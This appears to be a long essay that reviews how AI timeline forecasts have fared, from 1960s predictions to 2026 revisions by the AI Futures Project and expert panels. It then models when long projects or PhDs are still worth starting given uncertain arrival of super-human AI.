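People have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and several of their dates have already passed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Even if today's systems fulfill these predictions, Simon was wrong by forty years and Minsky by about thirty.

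Most of their colleagues seem to have been more cautious. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in or near the field how long it would take to build computers with adult human intelligence. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reproduce the answers in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*: 0% chose five years, 1% ten years, 17% twenty years, 19% fifty years and 25% more than fifty. These figures add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages. Either way, 29% of those who gave a date (18 out of 62) expected human-level AI within twenty years, and 40% expected it to take more than fifty.

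Simon and Minsky made their predictions in public, and public predictions tend to be earlier than survey answers. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares published predictions with surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the published predictions, typically by around a decade, and the rest roughly agreed with them. People who expect AI soon have something more exciting to say, so they are presumably more likely to say it publicly. A researcher who gets a timeline from talks and podcasts is probably hearing earlier dates than the field as a whole would give.

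### Predicting AI within one's own lifetime

Sutton told researchers that human-level AI might well arrive in their lifetimes, but a sceptic could reply that people always say this. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed that AI experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, perhaps just in time to save them from dying. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau. Sutton fits this pattern rather well because he was in his late fifties in 2015 and would be in his early eighties in 2040.

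In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested the idea on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. For 55 predictions, they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, and they measured the gap between the forecaster's expected death and the predicted arrival of AI.

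If the law were true, most of the gaps would be close to zero. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) were within five years of zero. If the gaps were spread evenly over fifty years, 20% would fall in that ten-year window, so there is little evidence of a lifetime effect.

AI Impacts checked this in another way, after removing duplicates and doubtful entries from the database. Under the law, a 30-year-old should predict a wait of about fifty years and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and predicted wait should be strongly negatively correlated. The correlation was −0.017, practically zero. Sutton's forecast may still be wrong, but we have little reason to dismiss it as a wish to live long enough to see AI.

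Armstrong and Sotala found more support for the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. In their data, 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A twenty-year forecast is convenient for experts because it makes their work sound relevant, but nobody can prove it wrong until late in their careers.

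They call this weak evidence that experts prefer that range, and about two-thirds of the experts gave a date outside it. Most of the predictions were also made within twenty years of one another, so the database can't show much about whether AI has "always" seemed twenty years away. Still, Sutton's 2015 median was 25 years away, and the expert panel's median this spring, 2050, was 24 years away. Either forecast could still be right, but a planner should probably treat "about twenty years" as closer to "I don't know" than it sounds.

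Expertise helped so little because experts become good at judgements that they make repeatedly and that soon turn out right or wrong, as weather forecasters do. AI experts had no such practice because human-level AI had never arrived. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish progress that needs only effort and money from progress that needs a new idea. People can often predict the first kind, as they did with the growth of computing power, but they have little chance of predicting the second.

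Forecasters who extrapolated computing power have a mixed record. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whose chart Sutton showed in 2015, predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted AGI for the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) credits this method with a surprisingly good record compared with other predictions of the time. That may turn out to be right, but AGI hasn't arrived, so the assessment rests partly on old forecasts agreeing with new ones.

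### Forecasts that came true early

Sutton projected a computer Go champion in 2025. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one in March 2016, fourteen months after Sutton's talk. His trend line covered only programs that choose moves by playing out huge numbers of sample games. AlphaGo combined that kind of search with deep neural networks. Sutton had praised these networks in the same talk for their recent success at recognising speech and objects, but he did not include them in his projection.

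Some earlier experts were far more doubtful about AI in general. In 2006, the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference marking fifty years of AI research asked participants for the earliest that machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to Müller and Bostrom, 41% of the 123 people who answered said in more than fifty years and another 41% said never. Only 7% expected it within 25 years, or by 2031. When Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do most jobs as well as a typical person by 2040. Part of the difference is due to the different respondents and the different question.

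The last two years provide better evidence, because forecasters made numerical predictions about things that have since happened. Todd scored his own predictions, some of which he had made in August 2025 as a member of the same expert panel, along with those of several other groups:

| What they predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
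| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic about AI than most of the panel, but FrontierMath scores still roughly reached the level he had forecast for 2030 more than three years early. He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. He also misread low scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as equivalent to a rise from 10% to 12%, when it is a doubling and so equivalent to a rise from 10% to 20%.

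Mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers who had published at leading conferences estimated when AI would solve an outstanding mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need a new insight. Armstrong and Sotala had thought people couldn't predict this kind of progress, and had observed that mathematicians seldom even try to say when a major problem will be solved.

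According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly, and reading their "in six months" as "in six to eighteen months" would have given fairly accurate forecasts. Superforecasters earned their reputation on world politics, where predicting that little will change is usually right. That habit may have led them to underestimate AI progress.

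The panel's errors about near-term progress don't necessarily mean that its 2050 date for AGI is also far too late. The superforecasters made the largest near-term errors, yet their median date for AGI was 2047, slightly earlier than the experts'. Progress on benchmarks is also unusually easy to underestimate, because companies work to raise their scores once a test becomes well known. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. A forecaster who had relied on that rule alone would have beaten most of the panel on FrontierMath.

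Forecasts of social effects have held up better. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large change in employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one. This was fairly easy to predict, since neither changes much in most eighteen-month periods. Most forecasters underestimated how much AI would be used at work, expecting it to assist with 4% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when the actual figure was 5.7%. But people who expected AI to replace a whole profession quickly, as Geoffrey Hinton did with radiologists in 2016, have usually been too early.

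### Asking the same question in two ways

Experts' long-range dates also depend so much on the wording of the question that experts seem not to have a settled view. The clearest example is AI Impacts' 2023 survey, where the forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, gives the definition respondents saw. An occupation is fully automatable when machines can do it without help, better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that all occupations are fully automatable, leaving aside jobs such as jury service where being human is itself an advantage. The definition doesn't require employers to deploy the machines, even though Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by the time deployment takes.

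Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be almost the same. The respondents who got the labour question had first estimated dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. Perhaps people think of benchmarks when they read "every task", but of everything that could go wrong in an operation when they read "surgeon".

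*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same gap in an earlier survey of 352 researchers, who predicted that full automation of labour was 122 years away, much later than machines that could beat people at every task. The predicted date for full automation then moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. A 48-year shift in one year suggests that researchers had little basis for these forecasts.

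The survey also found a smaller effect, of 10 to 15 years, from asking some respondents for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of arriving and others for the chance that it would arrive by a given year. Researchers can check their own forecasts by answering both questions. Someone whose median is 2045 should give less than a 50% chance of arrival by 2040. If their initial answer is 60%, their two forecasts conflict, and they don't yet have a timeline to plan with.

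### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project forecasts full-time, publishes its reasoning, and has released enough of its past forecasts to check how steady its dates have been. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Some members thought 2027 was close to the most likely year, but the scenario ran faster than any of their median forecasts. Many readers nevertheless took 2027 as the group's confident prediction. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives median dates for what the group calls top-expert-dominating AI, from Kokotajlo and from Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario with an excellent record in forecasting competitions.

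| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's earlier changes were even larger. His median was roughly 2070 in 2018, roughly 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November.

In 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast to later dates, mostly because it changed its model. In December, its new model put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous one had, a shift the group attributed more to changes in the model than to new evidence about AI. In particular, the new model predicted that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was already getting a large speed-up of this kind, so an important part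 of the revision seems to have made the forecast less accurate.

Newspapers then reported that the group had postponed its doomsday. Several compared the old most likely year, 2027, with a median or a model output from the new forecast, which made the change look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years.

By April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, meaning AI that a company would rather keep than its entire staff of software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), new data had shown that the length of task AI could handle was doubling faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at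 tasks that take a person three years, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new estimate of one doubling every four months, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

In August, Lifland and colleagues reported only slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder was now November 2027, and Lifland's was January 2030. They used three methods, based on task lengths, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. The forecasters found it somewhat encouraging that all three gave similar dates.

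In a simplified version of the method based on programmers, the forecast date depends heavily on a few guesses. This version assumes that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast, and that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. That quantity must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in May 2028. If only the doubling time changes, to the 3.5 months the group inferred from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it arrives in about November 2027. If only the current speed-up changes, to 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo regards as roughly the lowest plausible figure, it arrives in spring 2030.

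The group's greater confidence lasted less than three months, until METR's assessment reported the speed-up that had less than a 4% chance under the group's most aggressive model. Lifland and colleagues estimated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and they moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027.

An event with a 4% chance happens about once in 25 tries, so the surprise doesn't prove that the model was wrong, but it should lower confidence in it. Someone who was 90% confident in the model in August, and who thought a speed-up this large had a 40% chance if the model was wrong, should have been only 47% confident in it after November (0.036 out of 0.076). The new forecast also uses other methods, but the people who chose them are the same ones who were surprised.

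Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario, *AI 2027*, has been more accurate than their median forecasts. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the two put it at 70 to 90%. The scenario, which many people dismissed as wild, was modestly too fast, and its revenue figures were too low. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that point.

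### Basing decisions on a model

In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (June 2025), a computational physicist who writes as titotal found that the model behind *AI 2027* had errors in its code and little justification for several of its assumptions. titotal objected most to people basing life decisions on the model, which some apparently had. Before anyone acts on a model's predictions, titotal wants the model either to have a strong theoretical basis or to have matched existing data.

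*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* admitted some outright errors but disagreed with most of the criticism. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic had found moved one version of the model's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The response argued that the alternative to a model is a gut feeling, and that using both is better than using a gut feeling alone. It compared the work to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which can't predict a war precisely but can leave people better prepared for one.

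A 27-month error is large enough to change many career decisions, and a student who left university in spring 2025 because of a model's August 2027 forecast was relying on a date that its makers soon had to correct. But a student who ignored the model also had to assume something about the future, and a rough, unwritten assumption is harder to correct. Students could reasonably have learned from the model that AI might automate coding within a few years, while giving almost no weight to the month and year.

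Later events don't settle the argument. By August 2026 Kokotajlo expected an automated coder in November 2027, close to the date from the faulty model, although Lifland still expected it in 2030. If AI does automate coding in 2027, the original date will have been nearly right, but possibly by luck, since the model had known errors.

Kokotajlo deserves more attention than the model does. In 2021 he published a story, written almost entirely from intuition, about the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as reading like a slightly garbled but basically reasonable history, though that blog's author helped write *AI 2027* and so is not an independent judge.

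### What a planner can infer

Recent errors in forecasting AI's abilities have mostly been underestimates, but someone who has to plan around these forecasts may not be able to correct for that by moving every date earlier. The argument for doing so is that forecasters who can tell which way their next revision will probably go should make it now. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2031, which suggests that he could have moved it further each time. But over the next nine months it went back to 2035, so anyone who had bet on a sixth move earlier would have lost.

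It seems better to correct different forecasts by different amounts. Experts' estimates have been much too late for tasks that AI can practise and whose answers a computer can check, so a mathematician or programmer has good reason to expect capable AI sooner than a typical survey predicts. There is much less reason, based on past forecasts, to expect jobs, budgets and institutions to change earlier than predicted. A hospital researcher could expect AI to surpass them at analysing data well before the date in the survey and still expect the hospital to employ them for years afterwards.

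Kokotajlo's median went from 2028 to the end of 2030 and back to 2029 within a year, although he has thought about the question for over a decade. A researcher who changed direction each time would probably have finished little. A plan that makes sense if the median is 2028 but not if it is 2031 depends on a difference about as large as the first of those shifts. Researchers whose plans work at both dates can ignore most of the updates. The exception is large new evidence. METR's assessment may well be an example, because it changed the minds of several people who disagree about much else.

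The November forecast can also be tested in about fourteen months, whereas Simon's readers had to wait twenty years to find out that he was wrong. If no superhuman AI researcher exists at the end of 2027, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI down, the group's forecast will have failed. A researcher who can put off an irreversible decision until then will know much more about how far to trust the next forecast.

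## When is a long project or a PhD still worth starting?

Some decisions can't wait until the end of 2027. Doctoral programmes have application deadlines, and a laboratory may have to decide this winter whether to begin a five-year experiment. The forecasts vary too much for us to know when super-human AI will arrive, but even a rough forecast is enough to work out how much better a long project has to be than a short one to be worth choosing.

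### The chance of finishing in time

Suppose a project takes t years and would be worth B if it ended before super-human AI arrived. The chance of that is the survival probability S(t). If AI arrives first, the project may still keep some share a of its value, so its expected value is

B × [S(t) + a × (1 − S(t))]

When nothing survives arrival, a is zero and the expected value is just B × S(t).

Ord applies the simple version to writing a book. He thinks a book needs about five years to have a real effect, including time to plan it, find a publisher, write it, and wait a year or more after publication. He gives a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives in that time, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Ord hesitated to start his earlier book, *The Precipice*, because he feared AGI was too close, and after it came out he believed there was no time for another. He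 now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

A person's best project will often still be their best choice after losing a fifth of its value, because the best option is often several times better than the second best.

Suppose that super-human AI has the same chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, and that a project is worth nothing if AI arrives before it is finished. If the median wait is m years, the chance that AI has not arrived after t years is S(t) = 2^(−t/m). A five-year project then has a higher expected value than a one-year project if, once finished, it is worth more than S(1)/S(5) = 2^(4/m) times as much.

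That comparison ignores what the researcher would do with the four years left after the short project. Someone who could do five one-year projects in a row should compare the long project with all five together, as the last column of the table does. Without AI, the figure in both of the last two columns would be 1.

| Median wait | Chance of finishing a five-year project in time | Value needed, relative to one one-year project | Value needed, relative to five one-year projects together |
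|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 87% | 1.12 times | 1.06 times |
| 12 years | 75% | 1.26 times | 1.13 times |
| 4 years | 42% | 2 times | 1.46 times |
| 2 years | 18% | 4 times | 2.25 times |
| 1 year | 3% | 16 times | 6.2 times |

The last column gives the fairer comparison for most researchers. Its figures are lower because AI might also arrive before the later short projects are done. With a 12-year median, for example, the chances of finishing each of the five short projects in time are 94.4%, 89.1%, 84.1%, 79.4% and 74.9%. They average 84.4%, which is 1.13 times the long project's 74.9%.

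Halving the median time to super-human AI squares the value ratio that a long project needs over a single short one. Going from 24 years to 12 raises the ratio from 1.12 to 1.26, a change few people could notice in their estimates of what a project is worth. Going from two years to one raises it from 4 to 16. So a researcher choosing a project can mostly ignore whether the median is 2038 or 2050, but not whether it is 2027 or 2028.

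The results for very short medians also depend heavily on the assumption that projects lose all their value when super-human AI arrives. If both projects kept 10% of their value, the required advantage would fall from 16 to 4.3 at a one-year median, but only from 1.26 to 1.23 at a 12-year median. People who expect super-human AI next year should therefore think hard about what would still be useful afterwards, while people who expect it in the 2040s can ignore this question.

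### Where a constant yearly chance misleads

"AGI within ten years" and "AGI in about ten years" lead to different plans. Someone confident that AGI is about ten years away can train for five years and then work for five. But if they think AGI has the same chance of arriving each year, with a median of ten years, their forecast implies a 29% chance that it arrives during the training.

In real forecasts, the chance of arrival varies from year to year. Ord's median is about 12 years. A constant yearly chance with that median would give a 16% chance of arrival within three years and a less than 1% chance of a wait of more than a century, but Ord gives 10% for each. The simple formula thus gives a higher chance of arrival in the next few years than Ord does. On his figures, a five-year project has to be worth between 1.13 and 1.25 times as much as a one-year project, rather than the 1.26 in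 the table.

The error can be larger for a researcher who is torn between two views, such as one who gives equal weight to a median wait of one year and a median wait of 24 years. The combined median is about 3.4 years, and the formula then gives a required advantage of 2.3. But averaging the two survival curves gives a 74% chance that AI hasn't arrived by the end of year one and a 45% chance that it hasn't arrived by the end of year five, so the required advantage is only 1.6. It is lower because, if AI doesn't arrive in the first few years, the slower view was probably right, and the long project is then fairly safe.

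The formula errs in the other direction for someone who thinks super-human AI is very unlikely to arrive next year but quite likely to arrive in 2029 or 2030. Under that forecast, shortening a project from four years to two could help far more than shortening one from eight to six.

Whatever the forecast, the t in S(t) is the time left until the project is finished, so years already spent don't count against it. At a two-year median, a new five-year project has to be worth four times as much as a one-year project to be an equally good choice. Once the five-year project has only one year left, it needs to be worth only as much as the one-year project. It can therefore make sense to finish a project that wouldn't be worth starting today.

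Some people plan around a few possible dates for AGI instead of a probability curve. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* recommends this to newcomers who drop everything for urgent work, though they may lack the experience to contribute much to it. Each newcomer writes down how likely they think AGI is in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and what they would do if they were certain of each date. They then estimate how much good each plan would do, multiply that by the probability of its date, and follow the plan with the highest result.

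This exercise is quick, but it undervalues short plans, because a plan made for 2027 usually still works if AGI comes in 2042. Suppose the three dates have chances of 30%, 40% and 30%. A short plan does 2 units of good whichever date is right, and a long plan does 5 units but only if AGI comes in 2042. The exercise counts each plan only under the date it was made for, so the short plan gets 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 and the long plan gets 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. But the short plan's expected value is 2, which is higher than the long plan's. People who use this method should work out what each plan achieves under every date.

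### Growing fields

Long projects have another disadvantage in fields that are attracting many new people. If a contribution loses 20% of its value each year because others are doing more of the same work, a four-year delay leaves it with 0.8⁴, or 41%, of its value. The long project then has to be about 2.4 times as valuable to make up for the field's growth alone. Multiplying this by the required advantage over a single one-year project gives a total required advantage of 2.7 times for a 24-year median, 3.1 times for a 12-year median and 39 times for a one-year median.

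Ord thinks that for work on AI safety and governance, the loss of value as more people enter the field is sometimes larger than the risk of finishing too late. If work loses 20% of its value each year, this effect is larger for anyone whose median forecast for super-human AI is more than about three years away. A student whose median is 2040 might therefore have good reason to hurry, but mainly because other people are entering the field.

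The adjustment doesn't apply to every subject. Few people expect a rush of new researchers into medieval land law, so a historian of the subject could spend five years on a book without much worry that the field will become crowded. In a shrinking field, the same work might even become more valuable with time.

Ord had considered the timing of work well before the current forecasts. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, written in 2014, was concerned with threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. He argued that people are nearsighted about time. Somebody who spends ten years on a distant problem may discover that it was the wrong problem, or that others would have solved it anyway, so specific research is often better done later. Four considerations favour acting early:

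- Changing course helps more the sooner it happens.
- Skills last, so people should acquire them while they have many years left to use them. (His example is a university degree.)
- Some work produces more work later, for instance by persuading other people to join.
- Some research has many stages that have to follow one another, and extra people can't do them all at once.

Ord thought that specific research done early could be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, because distant problems are hard to see clearly. He thought early work on growing the field or setting its direction could be worth ten times as much as the same work done later. Surveys at the time gave a median of 2040 or 2050 for human-level AI, so he recommended building up people and resources first. A shorter forecast weakens the argument for getting a degree early, which depends on having many years to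 use it. It also weakens the argument for delaying specific research, because the problem is now close enough to see fairly well.

Cotton-Barratt (2015) put some of this into equations in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, comparing safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years later. The value of a little extra work is v = p × m, where p is the chance of facing the problem and m (not the median here) is the chance that the extra work solves it. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he expects the chance of success to grow with the logarithm of total effort x. An extra unit of effort then adds to that chance in proportion to 1/x, so doubling others' effort halves the value of one more person. The 20% yearly loss above corresponds to a field that grows by 25% a year, since 1/1.25 = 0.8.

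In his first model, today's work has no effect on how much work other people do later. The value of work for early arrival, relative to work for late arrival, is the product of three ratios. Cotton-Barratt used median estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute:

1. Early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival.
2. Today's work would be 1.5 times as relevant if AI came early.
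3. The late problem would receive 10 times as much work in total before anyone needed the solution.

The product is 3.3, so work for early arrival was about three times as valuable, even though early arrival was much less likely. In the second model, extra work attracts more work and each field keeps growing exponentially, so a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost when the solution is needed, whatever the date. This leaves only the 0.22 and a factor of 3, because the early problem was estimated to have received a third as much work so far. Their product is 0.66, which makes work for late arrival about one and a half times as valuable.

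The two models were deliberately extreme, and Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between them. The first model's result also ranges from 0.12 to 153, depending on whether the lowest or highest estimate is used for each ratio, so he was right to treat the results as a weak reason to favour early scenarios.

The second model does help to identify which long projects survive the neglectedness adjustment. A result that others will soon duplicate loses value as a field grows, but work that makes the field grow may not. Ord's examples are a charitable movement that he co-founded in 2009, which now has more than 10,000 members, and the field of AI governance, which had hardly any researchers ten years ago and now has hundreds. (Both are successes chosen afterwards, and most attempts to found a field presumably fail.)

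### The 2023 argument about PhDs

A PhD is the long project that most young researchers have to decide about. Alex Lawsen argues in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023) that timelines should have little influence on that decision. Lawsen was a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours and wrote the post in a personal capacity.

He started from a forecast on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The median date for AGI was July 2027, before a new six-year PhD would end, but the forecast also gave a 41% chance that AGI would come after January 2029, about six years away. Excluding the 9% chance it gave that AGI had already arrived, someone who spent six years on a PhD had a 41/91, or 45%, chance of finishing before AGI. Even if all work after AGI were worthless, the PhD would be worthwhile if it made the student's later work a bit more than twice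 as valuable.

The 45% is the chance that the student will have any career left after the degree, but the student wants to know what share of their expected working time would be left. The two are equal if the chance of super-human AI arriving is the same every year and the student never retires. The next table gives the multiplier for a six-year PhD at the start of a 40-year career, again assuming that work done after the AI arrives is worth nothing. The last column also counts the research that students do during the degree, assuming they produce half as much as they would in another job.

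| Median wait | Multiplier if the student produces nothing during the PhD | Multiplier if the student produces half as much |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| 24 years | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| 12 years | 1.48 | 1.24 |
| 4 years | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 1 year | 64 | 32 |

Lawsen thought it was badly wrong to count a PhD as six years of delay. He saw it as closer to an entry-level research job, though in the US the first year or two may be mostly classes. He pointed to influential AI safety research that students had done during their degrees. If students produce as much as they would elsewhere, they lose no working time and the multiplier is 1 at every median. People who skip the degree also spend their first couple of years learning, and some careers aren't open to them.

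The strongest part of Lawsen's case is that whether a student gets close to that much done depends on the supervisor, the research group, the topic and the student's own temperament. At a 12-year median, moving from a programme where students produce nothing to one where they produce half as much lowers the multiplier from 1.48 to 1.24. Doubling the median to 24 years instead lowers it only to 1.30. A student deciding between two offers would probably learn more from an hour with the supervisors' current students than from another hour reading forecasts.

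Tristan Cook, who had relatively short timelines, replied that the forecasts are still relevant. He argued that because most estimates had become shorter, fewer people should do PhDs than before, and those who do should be a better fit. Lawsen doubted that anyone should try to decide how many people a community needs in each career. But Cook's point also applies to people deciding for themselves. The multiplier rises as the median falls, so anyone who only just favoured a PhD at the longer median should now decide against it.

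Todd's more serious objection was that Lawsen's calculation treated all work before AGI as equally valuable. Todd thought the AI safety field was probably growing by more than 40% a year and might still be growing by 10 to 20% when AGI arrived. He concluded that an extra year of work in 2023 could be worth 3 to 10 times as much as one ten years later. Growth of 10 to 20% a year compounds to a factor of 2.6 to 6.2 over ten years, so the top of his range requires faster growth. Even so, a factor of 3 would matter far more than most differences between forecasts. He added that ten people working for ten years achieve far more than a hundred people working for one, because some research has to happen in sequence.

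Lawsen accepted that he had left out growth, but said he had also left out several things that favour a PhD. Researchers working just before AGI can draw on a much better picture of what it will be like. Experienced researchers may become more useful as a field grows, because newcomers need someone to direct them. Work done after AGI will probably also still have some value.

He was less sure whether being able to change one's mind later favours starting a PhD. Leaving a PhD is easier than entering one later, which favours starting. But if a student learns that AGI is closer than expected only because it has arrived, it is too late to switch. A student who expected AGI soon and learns that it is far off still has time to change plans, which favours acting as though AGI were close.

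The chance to leave seems to deserve more weight than either of them gave it. A student who could leave with a master's degree after two years is committing to two years, with the option of four more. If the median time until AI arrives is four years, the chance of completing two years before then is 71%, against 35% for all six. The option is valuable only to students who will use it, and many find leaving hard because it feels like failure. One researcher decided, before starting a doctorate in AI safety, to review the choice later, and found that this made leaving much easier.

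### Can a PhD double someone's output?

If the median forecast for super-human AI is four years away, a PhD has to make its holder two or three times as productive to be worth starting. Gleave's *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* gives a reason to think it sometimes could. A shortage of research leads, who choose the questions and direct other people's work, is one of the main constraints in AI safety. Research leads have to be very good at developing and evaluating research ideas. Gleave thinks a PhD teaches this well, and that the common alternatives, independent research and engineering jobs, are usually much worse at it.

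Research output varies a great deal between people, so a threefold improvement from doing a PhD isn't absurd. But the degree's effect is hard to separate from selection, since people who finish good PhDs would probably have done well elsewhere. Critics also point out that PhD students get feedback slowly. They may wait months or years to find out whether an idea worked, and may see a busy supervisor once a week. University groups often lack the computing power for experiments on the largest models. Many employers in machine learning also care more about a person's work than their degree.

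The critics' case is weakest for students who couldn't already get a good research job, since a funded PhD may be their quickest way to start doing research. A commenter on Lawsen's post had skipped a PhD partly because industry paid better, and later found that learning the skills PhD students typically develop took much more initiative when working independently.

### What the 2026 forecasts change

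Some newer forecasts make a PhD look better than Lawsen's figures did. The expert panel's forecast implies an 89% chance that AGI won't have arrived by 2033, when a six-year degree started now would end. Ord's implies a 71% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by then. By Lawsen's method, the degree would have to multiply later output by only 1.1 or 1.4 to be worth starting, compared with 2.2 in his 2023 calculation. The main reason for the difference is probably that Metaculus used a definition of AGI that is easier to meet. Lawsen thought that work would still have some value after AGI as Metaculus defined it.

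Kokotajlo's March figures leave a 37% chance of no arrival by 2033, which requires a multiplier of 2.7. The November forecast by Lifland and colleagues makes a PhD harder to justify. If the chance that top-expert-dominating AI arrives before 2028 is 50%, the middle of their range, and half of the remaining probability falls before 2033, then the chance of finishing a PhD before it arrives is 25%. The required multiplier is then 4, which few degrees could achieve.

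If such a forecast is right, the qualification itself is worth little, and a PhD is worth starting mainly for the research the student can do in the first year or two. That makes Lawsen's question about fit more important. A student who joins a group that is already running experiments could contribute before the end of 2027, but one who has to take two years of classes first probably couldn't.

Events in 2026 have also weakened the premise that a student's own research adds much. In April, the MIT economist Isaiah Andrews reported that an AI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was substantially better than he was at proofs in convex analysis, a branch of mathematics that economists use. A thesis made up of such proofs now contributes less that a supervisor couldn't get from a machine. Other students may produce much more than before because they can use the same tools. Lawsen's point about experienced researchers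 could also apply to AI agents, which may need direction just as new students do, at least for a while. (A project that better tools would greatly shorten may be worth delaying.)

Cotton-Barratt's result would change with current forecasts. In 2015 his colleagues thought arrival by 2035 was about a fifth as likely as arrival in the following fifty years. Under Ord's present forecast, the two are about equally likely. Changing only that ratio to 1 raises the first model's result from 3.3 to 15 and the second model's from 0.66 to 3, so both now favour work for early arrival. The 15 and the 3 are not usable as they stand, because the other estimates are eleven years old and far more people now work on AI safety. But the case for a long project in AI safety can no longer rest on the claim that early arrival is much less likely than late arrival.

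A student who starts now will also see the forecasts change many times. As of April, the AI Futures Project planned to revise its dates every quarter, which would mean about twenty revisions during a five-year degree. It seems better to review the decision once a year, and after any major new evidence, than every quarter.

### Finishing a degree and seeking an academic job

A student close to finishing a PhD faces a much easier choice. In *Letter to a PhD student*, the mathematician David Bessis replied to someone who was completing a doctorate and asked whether it was all for nothing if AGI was one to three years away. Bessis, who had left a permanent research post at 35 and returned to full-time intellectual work as an author 15 years later, told the student to complete the PhD. He treated whether to look for a postdoctoral or tenure-track position as a separate question, which depended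 on the student's opportunities, constraints and priorities.

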